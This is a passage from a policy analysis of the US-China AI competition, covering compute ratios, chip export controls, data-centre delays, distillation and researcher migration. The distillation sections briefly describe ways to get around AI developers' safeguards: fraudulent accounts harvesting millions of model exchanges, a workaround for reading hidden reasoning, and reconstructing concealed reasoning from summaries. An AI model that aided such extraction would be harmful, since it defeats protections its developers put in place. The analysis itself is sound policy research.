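|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3.25 | 6 | 8 |
| 7 | 5.6 | 9.1 | 16.8 | 22.5 |
| 16 | 8 | 13 | 24 | 32 |

The slow rates fit badly with the gap observed so far. Epoch AI has found that Chinese labs are seven months behind on average. If 16 times the compute gave a 24-month lead, those labs would have had to make up about 17 months by other means. At IFP's rate they would need to make up only about six, and IFP attributes six and a half months to distillation.

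Fast rates such as MIRI's measure how quickly later developers reach a level that another developer has already reached. Those later developers can copy methods or train on a stronger model's outputs, so using such a rate and also subtracting the effect of distillation counts the same help twice.

IFP estimates that compute is worth 13 months and distillation 6.5, and the difference is almost exactly the published gap. If ChinaTalk is right to add two months to that gap for unreleased models, compute must be worth more than 13 months or distillation less than 6.5.

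Individual models can differ greatly from what the formula predicts. Epoch AI points out that the best models aren't always the ones with the most training compute. xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, for example, were probably inefficient for their size. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained R1, its reasoning model of January 2025, with about a tenth of the compute that OpenAI used for o1, though the figure for o1 is a guess. By IFP's rate, a lab with a tenth of the compute should be nearly 11 months behind, but R1 came close to o1 on some tests much sooner. Reasoning was a new technique that saved far more compute than most, so labs that adopted it jumped ahead. Epoch still concludes that labs with a tenth of the compute probably can't fully make up the difference.

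Lower spending also explains part of the shortage. *Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, and that export controls made compute about 60% more expensive for them. At that price, a quarter of the money buys less than a sixth of the compute. Without the controls it would have bought a quarter, and at IFP's rate the difference is worth about two months. This is a low estimate of the controls' effect, because Chinese companies might have spent more if they had been free to buy the best chips.

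### The chips China could buy in the meantime

The chip controls show what regulatory delay can look like. The first rule, in October 2022, covered only chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of their connections to other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which kept most of the processing power but had slower connections. Both were legal to export until October 2023, when BIS dropped the connection limit and so brought them under the ban.

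Chinese companies had about a year to stock up on chips. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, the model R1 was built on, on 2,048 H800s. Supporters of tighter controls often blame the year's delay for DeepSeek's success. Chhabra argued more generally that the Biden administration's action was not "decisive or rapid enough".

The claim is plausible. DeepSeek used those chips, and Chinese ones would have been a poor substitute. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (August 2025) reported, nearly two years after the correction, that the company had put off a model because it couldn't train it on chips from Huawei, China's leading chip designer, as officials had encouraged. But nobody can say how many months DeepSeek gained from the H800s, because without them it could have rented chips abroad or bought weaker ones. If it had ended up with half the compute, IFP's rate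 implies its model would have come about three months later, but that fraction is only an assumption.

DeepSeek's claimed cost of $6 million covered only the final training run. It left out the experiments, which use most of a lab's compute, so the figure doesn't show that chips hardly matter.

AI chips need a special kind of very fast memory. The United States did not ban sales of this memory to China until December 2024, 26 months after the first chip rule. 80,000 Hours says that Huawei used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips in 2026 and relied on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes for the rest. The stockpiles would presumably be smaller if the ban had come in 2022.

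Since then Washington has both tightened and loosened its controls. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* describes the case of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia was allowed to sell in China. The Trump administration banned those sales in April 2025 and allowed them again four months later in return for a 15% fee. Beijing then rejected the chip, saying that Chinese firms should buy Chinese chips first.

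In December 2025, Trump decided to let Nvidia sell China a much better chip, the H200. The Council on Foreign Relations said this ended a policy, in place since 2022, of keeping "as large of a lead as possible". According to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, the H200 has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's 910C and 50% more memory bandwidth, which is how fast a chip can read its memory.

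The effect of H200 sales to China depends on how many chips are sold. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated that unlimited sales would cut the American advantage in compute made in 2026 from at least 21:1 to between 6.7:1 and 1.2:1. The Carnegie Endowment cites an IFP estimate that China would buy more than two million H200s in a year without limits on sales. ITIF was less worried, because Nvidia's next generation was due in 2026 and China would get good American chips but not the best. It also thought China already had more computing capacity than it was using.

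The United States approved H200 sales to China in January 2026, but Beijing again told its AI companies to hold off, to protect its own chip industry. Both governments have therefore delayed Chinese labs' access to the chips. 80,000 Hours reports that in 2026 the labs instead bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, which are normally used for gaming and design and fall just under the export limits.

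### Closing the rental routes

Chinese companies get most of their foreign compute by renting it. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data, because sending that much over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers containing Nvidia chips, and planned to train a model there and fly home with it. According to Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, the White House says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand.

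The Commerce Department's rule on rented compute took effect on 19 November 2026. It covers overseas data centres that provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Guidance on 1 December gave some existing providers until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue. Officials will decide case by case, so nobody yet knows how much access Chinese companies will keep.

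Early reports suggest that the rule could hurt Chinese labs. Zhipu missed its planned November release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5, and Reuters' sources say that the rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times). Tom's Hardware attributes the missed date to the chip shortage, but the rule had barely taken effect, so it can explain little of the delay. One source told Reuters that American labs' new safeguards against distillation were partly responsible.

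Moonshot is more exposed because it trains on rented compute and prefers overseas suppliers. It released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. A person with knowledge of the company told Reuters that losing all overseas access could stretch the usual six months between releases to 12 or more, and that Kimi K4 might not appear until about the middle of 2027. That delay of roughly six months would be almost as long as the American lead. The forecast is a worst case from one anonymous source, and Moonshot is already looking for compute in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

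Enforcement has worked before. When Washington threatened to limit sales of AI chips to Malaysia, the Malaysian government made exporters get a permit before sending such chips abroad. According to 80,000 Hours, the number of servers that China bought from Malaysia and Singapore dropped by roughly four-fifths afterwards.

### Could tighter controls lock in a longer lead?

Anthropic writes in *2028* (2026) that if the United States and its allies close the loopholes in chip controls and stop distillation, "it may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead". Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and would benefit from both measures.

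IFP's formula supports the lower end of that range. Without distillation, a 12-month lead requires a compute ratio of about 13 to one, and a 24-month lead requires about 170 to one. Anthropic cites a study estimating that stronger restrictions would leave America with roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector, which the formula converts to a lead of about 11 months.

A longer lead is possible if the gap in compute keeps growing. One scenario starts from a national ratio of seven to one between American and Chinese compute, with American compute growing 3.3-fold a year, the pace of the world's stock. China keeps the chips it has but adds only its own production, one unit for every 21 to 49 that the United States adds. After two years the ratio would be between 18 and 32 to one, which the formula converts into a lead of 13 to 16 months. A 24-month lead would require a much longer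 halving time than the recent gap suggests. All of these figures assume that distillation stops completely.

The main argument against tighter controls is that they speed up Chinese chipmaking. Chinese firms that can't buy from Nvidia have to buy from Huawei, and their money and engineers then help Huawei improve. *China's Z.ai and America's Self-Defeating AI Strategy*, an August 2025 opinion article in the Hindustan Times, makes this argument, and its evidence is that Zhipu's GLM-4.5 ran on only eight H20 chips. This is weak evidence because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one.

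Anthropic replies that Beijing set up its major self-sufficiency programmes, such as Made in China 2025, years before the controls. This shows that China would have sought self-sufficiency without them, but not that Chinese firms would have bought Huawei's chips if Nvidia's had been on sale. Beijing evidently doubted they would, since it turned away the H20 and held back the H200. But if Beijing protects Huawei's market itself, lifting American controls won't take away Huawei's customers.

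Huawei is still far behind. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates Huawei's output under assumptions the think tank calls very aggressive, including a 2025 figure twice the highest public estimate.

| Year | Huawei AI chips | Huawei's total computing power as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 800,000 | 5% |
| 2026 | 2 million | 4% |
| 2027 | 4 million | 2% |

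Huawei makes five times as many chips by 2027 but still falls further behind Nvidia, whose total grows more than tenfold over the same two years. The gap between individual chips is widening too. Tom's Hardware compares Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT, which can do two quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, with Nvidia's Rubin, which can do 35 to 50 quadrillion. But Huawei has done better at linking chips together. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes a Huawei network with a little under half the bandwidth of Nvidia's, compared with less than a tenth for the older standard.

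The critics may have a point even if Chinese chips don't match Nvidia's. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that he expects the gap in models to widen in the near term, but that the shift to domestic chips could leave China less vulnerable to supply restrictions over time. Paul Triolo, a consultant, called 2027 "a critical year" because it should become clear then whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs. The controls therefore seem to delay China by months now but leave somewhat less leverage over it later. That trade-off makes sense for someone who expects the next few years to be decisive, but less sense for someone who expects a contest lasting decades.

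### Permits and grid connections

American developers can buy the best chips but often struggle to find sites with enough power to run them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the costs, taxes and revenue of a 100-megawatt AI data centre over its twelve-year life in ten countries, not including China. They found that time to power, or how soon the centre starts running, matters more than anything else a government can influence. The table gives their estimates for a US centre, which is worth roughly $10 billion over its life.

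| Change | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| Opening one year late | $550 million |
| Electricity prices double | $441 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Opening three months late | $178 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, with buyers paying 60% of it | $172 million |

A year's delay costs about 5.5% of the centre's value. The centre can earn nearly $200 million a month, but the delay mostly postpones this income. The owner also buys the chips, by far the largest expense, near the end of construction, so less money is tied up while the permits come through.

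Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a data centre takes about 22 months to go from project approval to running chips in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These figures exclude the planning before construction, details of which companies rarely publish. In June 2025, OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips. That same month, the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in building AI "gigafactories", but a year later nobody had started building one. The European Union has less than 5% of the world's high-performance AI compute.

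The United States ranks second of the ten for the value of a data centre, and a one-year delay would drop it to fifth. These conclusions are tentative, since much of the relevant information is private.

Their model measures money, and a hundred megawatts is no longer enough to train a frontier model. IFP's rate gives a rough idea of how many months of lead the United States would lose if data centres were late. This assumes that American compute would normally grow 3.3 times in a year, and that some of the new capacity arrives a year late while China keeps to its schedule.

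| Share of the year's new American compute that arrives a year late | Lead lost |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 months |
| 50% | 2 months |
| 100% | 5.6 months |

Even a year's delay to every new data centre in the country would set the labs back by less than half a year, because they could keep using the chips they already had. With a halving time of 6 months instead of 3.25 months, the figure in the last row would be about ten months. Developers can also avoid part of the delay by building in Texas instead of California, or by generating power on site. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a company should be willing to pay at least double the usual American price for electricity to open a year sooner.

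They advise governments to focus on faster approvals and grid connections instead of subsidies. A government that can shorten the wait can ask for something in return, such as clean energy or investment in the grid.

### Why electricity doesn't replace chips

China has no such trouble with power. Chhabra told the Senate that China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times the American figure. It also keeps 80% to 100% more capacity than it needs, while American regional grids typically keep about 15% more. According to Freedom Frequency, China has 39 nuclear power plants under construction and the United States has none.

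ITIF quotes Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as saying that the biggest bottleneck for AI is power, not chips. That may well be true for an American company with a contract for Nvidia's best chips, but for a Chinese company the bigger bottleneck is chips. Qian explains that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and spare power is only useful for compute if there are advanced chips and memory to run on it.

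China can only partly make up for weaker chips by using more of them. It would take roughly 18 to 25 of Huawei's upcoming chips to do as many calculations as one Nvidia Rubin, before counting the extra work of linking them together, and Huawei can't get enough memory for the chips it makes now. The spare computing capacity that ITIF found in China probably doesn't help much with the largest training runs, since a Moonshot insider told Reuters that capacity inside the country couldn't make up for the loss of overseas chips.

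Wang argues in Freedom Frequency that if China ever solved its chip shortage, it would have almost every other advantage, though he thinks its chips will need at least another decade to come close to the best American ones. If the shortage ended, the United States would lose more months to slow permits than it does today, because China could use every new chip as soon as it left the factory.

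## What followers gain from leaders

Chinese labs are about half a year behind American ones, although their shortage of chips would suggest a gap of a year or more. The gap is probably smaller because a lab in second place can copy, buy or more easily work out what the leader had to discover. The more this helps Chinese labs, the less of its lead the United States would lose by slowing down.

### How the help arrives

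American developers have used most of the text on the internet, so they increasingly improve their models by reinforcement learning. The developer sets a model a problem, such as a hard piece of mathematics, lets it try many times, and strengthens whatever led to a right answer. Many attempts fail, and the developer pays for the computing behind all of them. A lab that distils a stronger model gets the successful solutions without paying for the failures. An article in the Hindustan Times compares distillation to learning with a tutor instead of alone.

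*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes other uses of American models. A lab can ask one to invent practice tasks, remove errors from a dataset, or grade the work of the lab's own model. Grading becomes more valuable as tasks get longer, because only a very capable model can judge whether a large program still works after another model has rewritten it.

Training materials also get cheaper with time. Frontier labs pay a premium for new datasets and practice environments, which are simulated tasks that a model attempts and software checks. ChinaTalk points out that sellers often offer the same materials to everyone a few months later at a much lower price. A lab that waits until the price has fallen to a tenth can buy them and spend the savings elsewhere.

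Methods spread through papers, gossip and researchers who change jobs, and sometimes through theft. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026), who heads a research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, says that a valuable secret may be a single sentence in an internal message. She cites an attacker who got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023, and Linwei Ding, who was convicted in January 2026 of stealing confidential files from Google, many of them about its AI chips. A thief who took a finished model's parameters would gain far more, because the model would work without further training, whereas a lab that uses distillation still has to build its own model.

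A leader also proves that something can be done. After OpenAI released the first reasoning model, several labs built their own within months, according to Epoch AI. AI Under Heaven, a newsletter on Chinese AI, cites a source who said DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars by now if OpenAI hadn't launched ChatGPT. DeepSeek had also been considering nuclear fusion and air taxis.

Followers still need time to catch up. A small academic team needed seven months to come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins. Even a lab that knew exactly what to do might need three months for the training run, as Epoch AI's Anson Ho points out, and the leader keeps advancing in the meantime.

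### What a student model learns

DeepSeek has published some of the clearest evidence about distillation. When it trained a small model on 800,000 examples written by its most powerful model, the small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%, according to the Hindustan Times article. DeepSeek also used its reasoning model R1 to teach several sizes of Qwen2.5, an older Alibaba model. The results below are from Epoch AI. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each piece of text it produces.

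| Model | Active parameters | AIME (mathematics contest) | MATH (mathematics problems) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Large student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Medium student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Small student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Smallest student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

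The large student model performs nearly as well as its teacher, R1. The smallest student, about 25 times smaller than R1, keeps most of R1's score on MATH but little more than a third of its score on AIME. Ho would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher matched its broad range of abilities. A lab therefore needs a fairly large model of its own before distillation can bring it near the frontier.

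These experiments probably overstate what followers can gain from distillation. DeepSeek owned the teacher model and could read all its reasoning, while American companies now try to hide their models' reasoning from outsiders. Distilled models may also do better on the tests their makers had in mind than on other work.

Ho tries to estimate from these results how much compute distillation saves. On GPQA, the student models matched models pre-trained with several times more compute, and on MATH they matched models pre-trained with at least a hundred times more. The gains look smaller across a wider range of skills. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training data, though distillation was only part of its training method. Ho guesses that distillation gives a lab the equivalent of several times more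 compute.

### From compute to months

The best-known estimate, in months, of what followers gain from distillation comes from the Institute for Progress. The institute starts from the 13-month lead that a 16-fold advantage in compute should give the top American labs. As ChinaTalk explains, it then estimates that distillation recovers about half of that lead, or 6.5 months, based on the little evidence available, such as DeepSeek's experiments with R1.

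80,000 Hours says distillation is like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. This follows from the institute's figures, in which each doubling of compute is worth 3.25 months. Distillation recovers two doublings, so a lab with a sixteenth of the leader's compute performs as if it had a quarter. The fourfold estimate also fits Ho's "several times", but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both estimates rely on the same DeepSeek experiments.

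The number of months distillation recovers depends on how many months a doubling is worth. A fourfold saving is two doublings, so if that estimate is right, distillation recovers four months when a doubling is worth two months and twelve when it is worth six.

ChinaTalk estimates that following as a whole saves Chinese labs slightly more than 6.5 months, because they also gain from cheaper data, stolen secrets and other people's discoveries. It therefore estimates that they would lag by 13 to 14 months without any following. Two other estimates also suggest that following shortens the lag.

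| Source | Lead now | Lead without the help | What the help includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress, as ChinaTalk reports it | about 6.5 months | 13 months | Distillation |
| ChinaTalk | 6–7 months | 13–14 months | All kinds of following |
| Fist and colleagues | 8 months | about 15 months | Distillation |
| Saif Khan, in the Hindustan Times | 3–6 months | almost double | Distillation |

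These four findings are not independent. ChinaTalk builds on the institute's work. Fist, Khan and colleagues also wrote *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* for the institute, and Khan is the expert quoted in the Hindustan Times article. The paper takes its figure of seven months from "an industry estimate", and American AI companies want the government to act against distillation.

The paper by Fist and colleagues also fits poorly with the institute's other estimate. It assumes that American companies have ten times as much compute as Chinese ones. If each doubling of compute adds 3.25 months, that would give the American companies a lead of about 11 months without distillation, not 15. A doubling may add more than 3.25 months, or the seven-month estimate may be too high. Half the lead is a reasonable central guess, but the evidence doesn't rule out a quarter.

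### How much the labs collect, and whether it matters

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of running more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek accounted for about 150,000 of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and MiniMax for 13 million. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, according to CNAS. In September Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. Alibaba accounted for 151 million of them.

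The figures come from Anthropic, which competes with these firms, and they leave out anything it failed to detect. But not all Chinese officials see a need to deny distillation. AI Under Heaven reports that *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main journal of theory, defended it in August as a legitimate technique that keeps AI development open.

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who helped build Olmo 3, assessed the February accusations. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would make a negligible difference to its next model, but that Moonshot and MiniMax could have collected enough data to improve a model noticeably. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange (a token is a word or part of one), that would be 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in Olmo 3's set of worked examples.

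Still, Lambert doubted that distillation was crucial to these labs, or that anyone could easily express its effect in months. Volume is a crude measure, because researchers have often found that a particular teacher's answers make the student worse. He also pointed to the growing role of reinforcement learning, in which a model has to learn from its own attempts. Another model's answers can't replace those attempts, and generating the attempts uses most of the compute. Lambert wrote this before Alibaba's campaign, which was many times larger than any that Anthropic had described in February.

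On this view, distillation mainly gives a model a head start. Reinforcement learning works poorly on a model that never solves a problem, because there is no success to reinforce, and solutions borrowed from a stronger model get it past that stage. But DeepSeek trained an early version of R1 without borrowed reasoning, and it worked, though the model was clumsier and the training less efficient. Chinese labs could also pay Chinese experts to write solutions, as American labs already pay experts to do. They would lose time and money if they lost access to Claude, but they could keep improving.

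That is a good reply to anyone who thinks Chinese progress would stop, but a weaker one to the Institute for Progress, which claims that distillation saves compute. Using chips less efficiently greatly hurts a lab that is short of them.

Better ideas probably can't make up for a shortage of chips. Epoch AI's Ho sees a case that they could, because scarcity pushes a lab like DeepSeek to try risky methods that might save compute, while a frontier lab has more to lose if such a method fails in its much larger training run. But Ho still expects labs with more compute to innovate faster. Smaller labs that copy other people's ideas also still have to run their own experiments, and MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on those than on final training runs.

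Since early 2025 the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the best American ones. America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that a regular cycle of distilling and releasing explains this steady gap better than independent innovation does. But Ho guesses that the gap in compute hasn't changed much either, which would also keep the lag steady.

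The pattern of skills is just as ambiguous. CNAS notes that Chinese models do better on programming and science than on abstract puzzles, as one would expect if they had copied the skills that are easiest to extract. But the same pattern would appear if Chinese labs had put their limited resources into the skills that customers pay for. A proper test would require training the same large model with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. CNAS adds that companies in such a competitive market would be unlikely to use distillation if they gained nothing from it. That is a fair point, but it shows only that distillation is worth its price to them.

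Two witnesses before Congress in April 2026 took positions in between. Toner thought distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese labs keep up. Chan said that it improves models only to a limited extent and pointed to the labs' own published innovations. Neither gave a number, and an effect equal to half the lead is just about compatible with both accounts.

The accusations also concern three particular labs, and Interconnected, whose author visited most of the leading Chinese labs, objects to Americans extending them to the whole country. But the national gap depends on China's best model, so it matters most whether the leading labs distil.

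### Can a copier take the lead?

In July 2026 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told its AI staff not to distil any model from outside the company. According to AI Under Heaven, the Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased him as saying that distillation mostly reproduces what Claude can already do, and that it might keep narrowing the gap with the Americans but would make it "difficult to truly surpass" them.

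The Information gave a different reason, that ByteDance wanted to avoid angering the White House. Both reasons could be true. The order also changed less than the headlines suggested, since ByteDance had banned the distillation of closed models in 2023. Zhang accepted that ByteDance was falling behind because it did without distillation. ByteDance can get by with weaker models for a while because it has income from other businesses, but a start-up that depends on selling its latest model may not be able to.

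Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, voiced a similar worry in 2024, saying that unless the country moved from imitation to originality, "China will forever be a follower." AI Under Heaven compares this with the Soviet Union, which copied American computer chips exactly and so stayed dependent on other people's designs. Some researchers at Chinese labs fear, more specifically, that if AI models begin to build their own successors, the process may need sophisticated infrastructure that a lab wouldn't develop by distilling.

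A model trained by distillation can surpass its teacher if it has good data and its makers release new versions quickly. Lambert's example is Anthropic's medium-sized model, Claude Sonnet, which was for a time better than the larger Opus. He thinks this was largely because Anthropic had distilled Sonnet well from versions of Opus. Lambert considers it unlikely, but not impossible, that Chinese labs will pass American ones this way.

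Imitation can also help a lab take the lead later. A lab that uses Claude to prepare its data saves its own chips for research, and a lab four months behind needs a smaller breakthrough to take the lead than one fourteen months behind. But the labs have to do original research at some point, and Zhang complains that copying gives them little reason to start.

### The test now under way

To make distillation harder, Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use software that flags attempts to extract it. In August someone found a workaround that let Chinese firms read the reasoning, and the companies moved to block it. Anthropic now also charges for requests that Claude refuses because it suspects distillation. The company says early evidence suggests these measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%, at a cost of perhaps 5 to 7% of its revenue. OpenAI says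 its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

Cutting the data by 99% would not necessarily cut the benefit by 99%. If the 180 million messages that Anthropic reported in September averaged as many tokens as Lambert assumed, they contained 1.8 to 4.5 trillion tokens. One percent of that is 18 to 45 billion, about as much as Olmo 3's whole set of worked examples. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1. However, the remaining data may be worth less without the reasoning, and matching a current frontier model takes far more data than teaching a small one.

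Distillers have other ways to learn from American models. Chinese resellers sell access to Claude through foreign proxies, and ChinaTalk reports that some also sell their customers' questions and answers as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved greatly when trained on the reconstructions. Anthropic may be unable to see what customers do with Claude through a cloud company such as Amazon, because Amazon promises not to share their inputs with the developers. Once one Chinese lab has distilled an American model, its rivals can distil that lab's model instead.

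The defences also protect some skills better than others. The answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number, so hiding the reasoning hides nearly everything useful. A model that writes software, however, has to edit files and run tests, often on the customer's own computer, where the customer can record every step. Chinese labs can train on those steps and check the code by running it.

The gap between American and Chinese models over the next year should show how much this help matters, which also bears on the downsides of holding American models back before release. The figures below start from today's gap of six to seven months. The first row assumes that Chinese labs progress at half their usual speed once they lose most of the help, since they can keep using the data they already have.

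| If this is true | Gap in December 2027 |
|---|---|
| Distillation is worth about half the lead, and the defences hold | 12–13 months |
| Distillation is worth about half the lead, but labs get round the defences | 6–7 months |
| Distillation is only a modest help | 6–7 months, perhaps after a slow start to the year |

A steady gap therefore wouldn't settle the argument, because it could mean either that the defences had failed or that they hadn't mattered. A wider gap would be ambiguous too, because the new rule on rented chips could also widen it. If Chinese labs lost half their compute, that alone could explain the nine-month gap that Tom's Hardware calls possible. A gap of 12 or 13 months would be much harder to explain by chips alone.

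If the defences are slowing Chinese labs down, the labs should lose more ground in mathematics than in programming, where the useful steps are still visible, whereas a shortage of chips should hurt both. ByteDance has little to lose from the new defences if it keeps to its ban, so it should gain on Alibaba and Moonshot if those two really relied on Claude. If it doesn't, Zhang may have given up less than he thought.

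## Talent

Distillation gives Chinese labs much of what American researchers have worked out, and Chinese companies can also try to hire the researchers. Some people argue that China trains so many AI researchers that the United States would fall behind if it slowed down. Others argue that American visa rules are already making the country lose its lead by keeping out or driving away people it depends on. Both claims depend on how many good researchers there are, where they work and how quickly that changes.

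### How to count researchers

The best-known count of AI talent is based on people who publish papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Its compilers take a sample of them and look up where each one took a first degree (a rough guide to where they come from) and where each one works. The think tank MacroPolo did this for the 2019 and 2022 conferences before it closed in 2025. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (Carnegie Endowment, September 2026) repeats the count for the 2025 conference, with a sample of 10,280 people, or 40% of that year's authors.

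The table's 2019 figures come from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025). The later figures come from *최상위 AI 인재들, 美보다 中 많이 선택…韓 4위 부상*, an article in the Korean newspaper 세계일보 that reported Ma and Yang's numbers in detail. "Chinese graduates" are people whose first degree came from a Chinese university, wherever they studied afterwards.

| Sampled NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
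|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| First degree from the United States | 20% | 20% | 13% |
| Working in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Chinese graduates working in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |
| Chinese graduates working in the United States | 56% | 32% | 21% |

The 2019 column rests on only 675 people, and its last two rows include students, so it is the least reliable.

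The United States now has a smaller share of the Chinese graduates who publish at NeurIPS, but the conference grew from 9,617 authors in 2022 to 25,677 in 2025. Scaling the samples up to the whole conference suggests that about 1,400 Chinese graduates were working in the United States in 2022 and about 3,100 in 2025. They also rose from about 32% to about 36% of authors working in the United States, because the share with American first degrees fell so much.

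China depends far less on foreign researchers than the United States does. According to the Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race*, 97% of the researchers working in China took their first degree in China, while 34% of those working in the United States took theirs in the United States. American immigration policy therefore matters much more to American labs than China's new scientist visa does to Chinese ones.

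### What the count leaves out

The sample includes only people with public career profiles, and it contains too many academics relative to people from industry. In 2022 the institution with the most authors was Google. In 2025 it was Peking University, while the South Korean university KAIST came third and Google seventh. Since Google builds some of the best models and KAIST doesn't, the ranking is a poor measure of who is close to the frontier. The very best researchers may also be distributed differently. In 2022 the United States was still by far the leading destination for roughly the top 2%, according to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*.

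Using the country of a researcher's first degree as a stand-in for origin misclassifies some people. Fei-Fei Li, a founder of modern computer vision, grew up in Sichuan but would count as American because her first degree is from Princeton.

The biggest gap in the data concerns people who return to China. Yang Zhilin, the head of Moonshot, took his first degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing and his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh. He would count as a Chinese graduate working in China, like a colleague who never left, so the 69% in the table mixes people who stayed with people who returned. Carnegie also reports that 30 Chinese graduates work in the United States for every American graduate in China, down from 46 in 2022. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* describes this as 30 moves in one direction for every move in the other, but a Chinese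 researcher who leaves California for Beijing isn't counted on either side of the ratio. The ratio is therefore poor evidence for Qian's view that talent flows only towards America.

Changes in the sample can reverse a trend. The share of top researchers at American organisations who had graduated from Chinese universities has risen by four points since 2022, when measured the same way in both years. Comparing today's 36% with the 38% that KrASIA cites for 2022, which comes from MacroPolo's smaller sample, would suggest a fall.

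Counts of all AI researchers vary more. Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* (2025) put the number in China at 30,000, using data from the company Digital Science. By November 2026 the same company's figure was 51,000, compared with 14,000 for the United States, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026). China's research workforce can hardly have grown by 70% in about 16 months, so the definition has probably changed.

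### Who stayed and who went home

To see whether Chinese researchers were leaving America, Sheehan and Zhuang followed up on the 100 Chinese graduates in the 2019 sample who had been at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten worked for Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors.

People often quote the finding that 87 of 100 researchers stayed in America beside the 36% share, but the two figures describe different groups. The 87 were already established in America by 2019, while the 36% includes everyone who has arrived since. Because the sample was only 100 people, the true share who stayed could be between about 79% and 92%. The 87% figure is close to the long-run stay rate for Chinese students who earn American doctorates, around 90%. So tension between the United States and China hadn't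 caused an exodus of established researchers, but the finding doesn't show how many younger ones decided not to come.

The ten who left were unusually important. Two founded companies, two took senior jobs at large technology firms and five became professors at leading universities. The ten included Yang, whose company had the highest-scoring Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index in November 2026.

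Well-known researchers have also returned to China, including Wu Yonghui, who left Google to run model research at ByteDance, and Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI to become Tencent's chief AI scientist. VietNamNet's *Lý do các nhà khoa học AI hàng đầu ồ ạt rời* reports that three headhunting firms told the Financial Times they had helped more than 30 researchers move back in a year, up from a handful the year before. Thirty people is about 1% of the roughly 3,100 Chinese graduates in America that the conference data imply, though other returnees will have moved without these headhunters. Some engineers also move the other way, such as several whom Meta recently hired from Alibaba.

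DeepSeek relies little on researchers who returned from abroad. The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, analysed the 356 researchers credited on the company's seven main papers and found that more than half had no record of an affiliation outside China. American visa rules could hardly have kept those researchers in the United States, since they had apparently never worked or studied there.

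### Staff and pay

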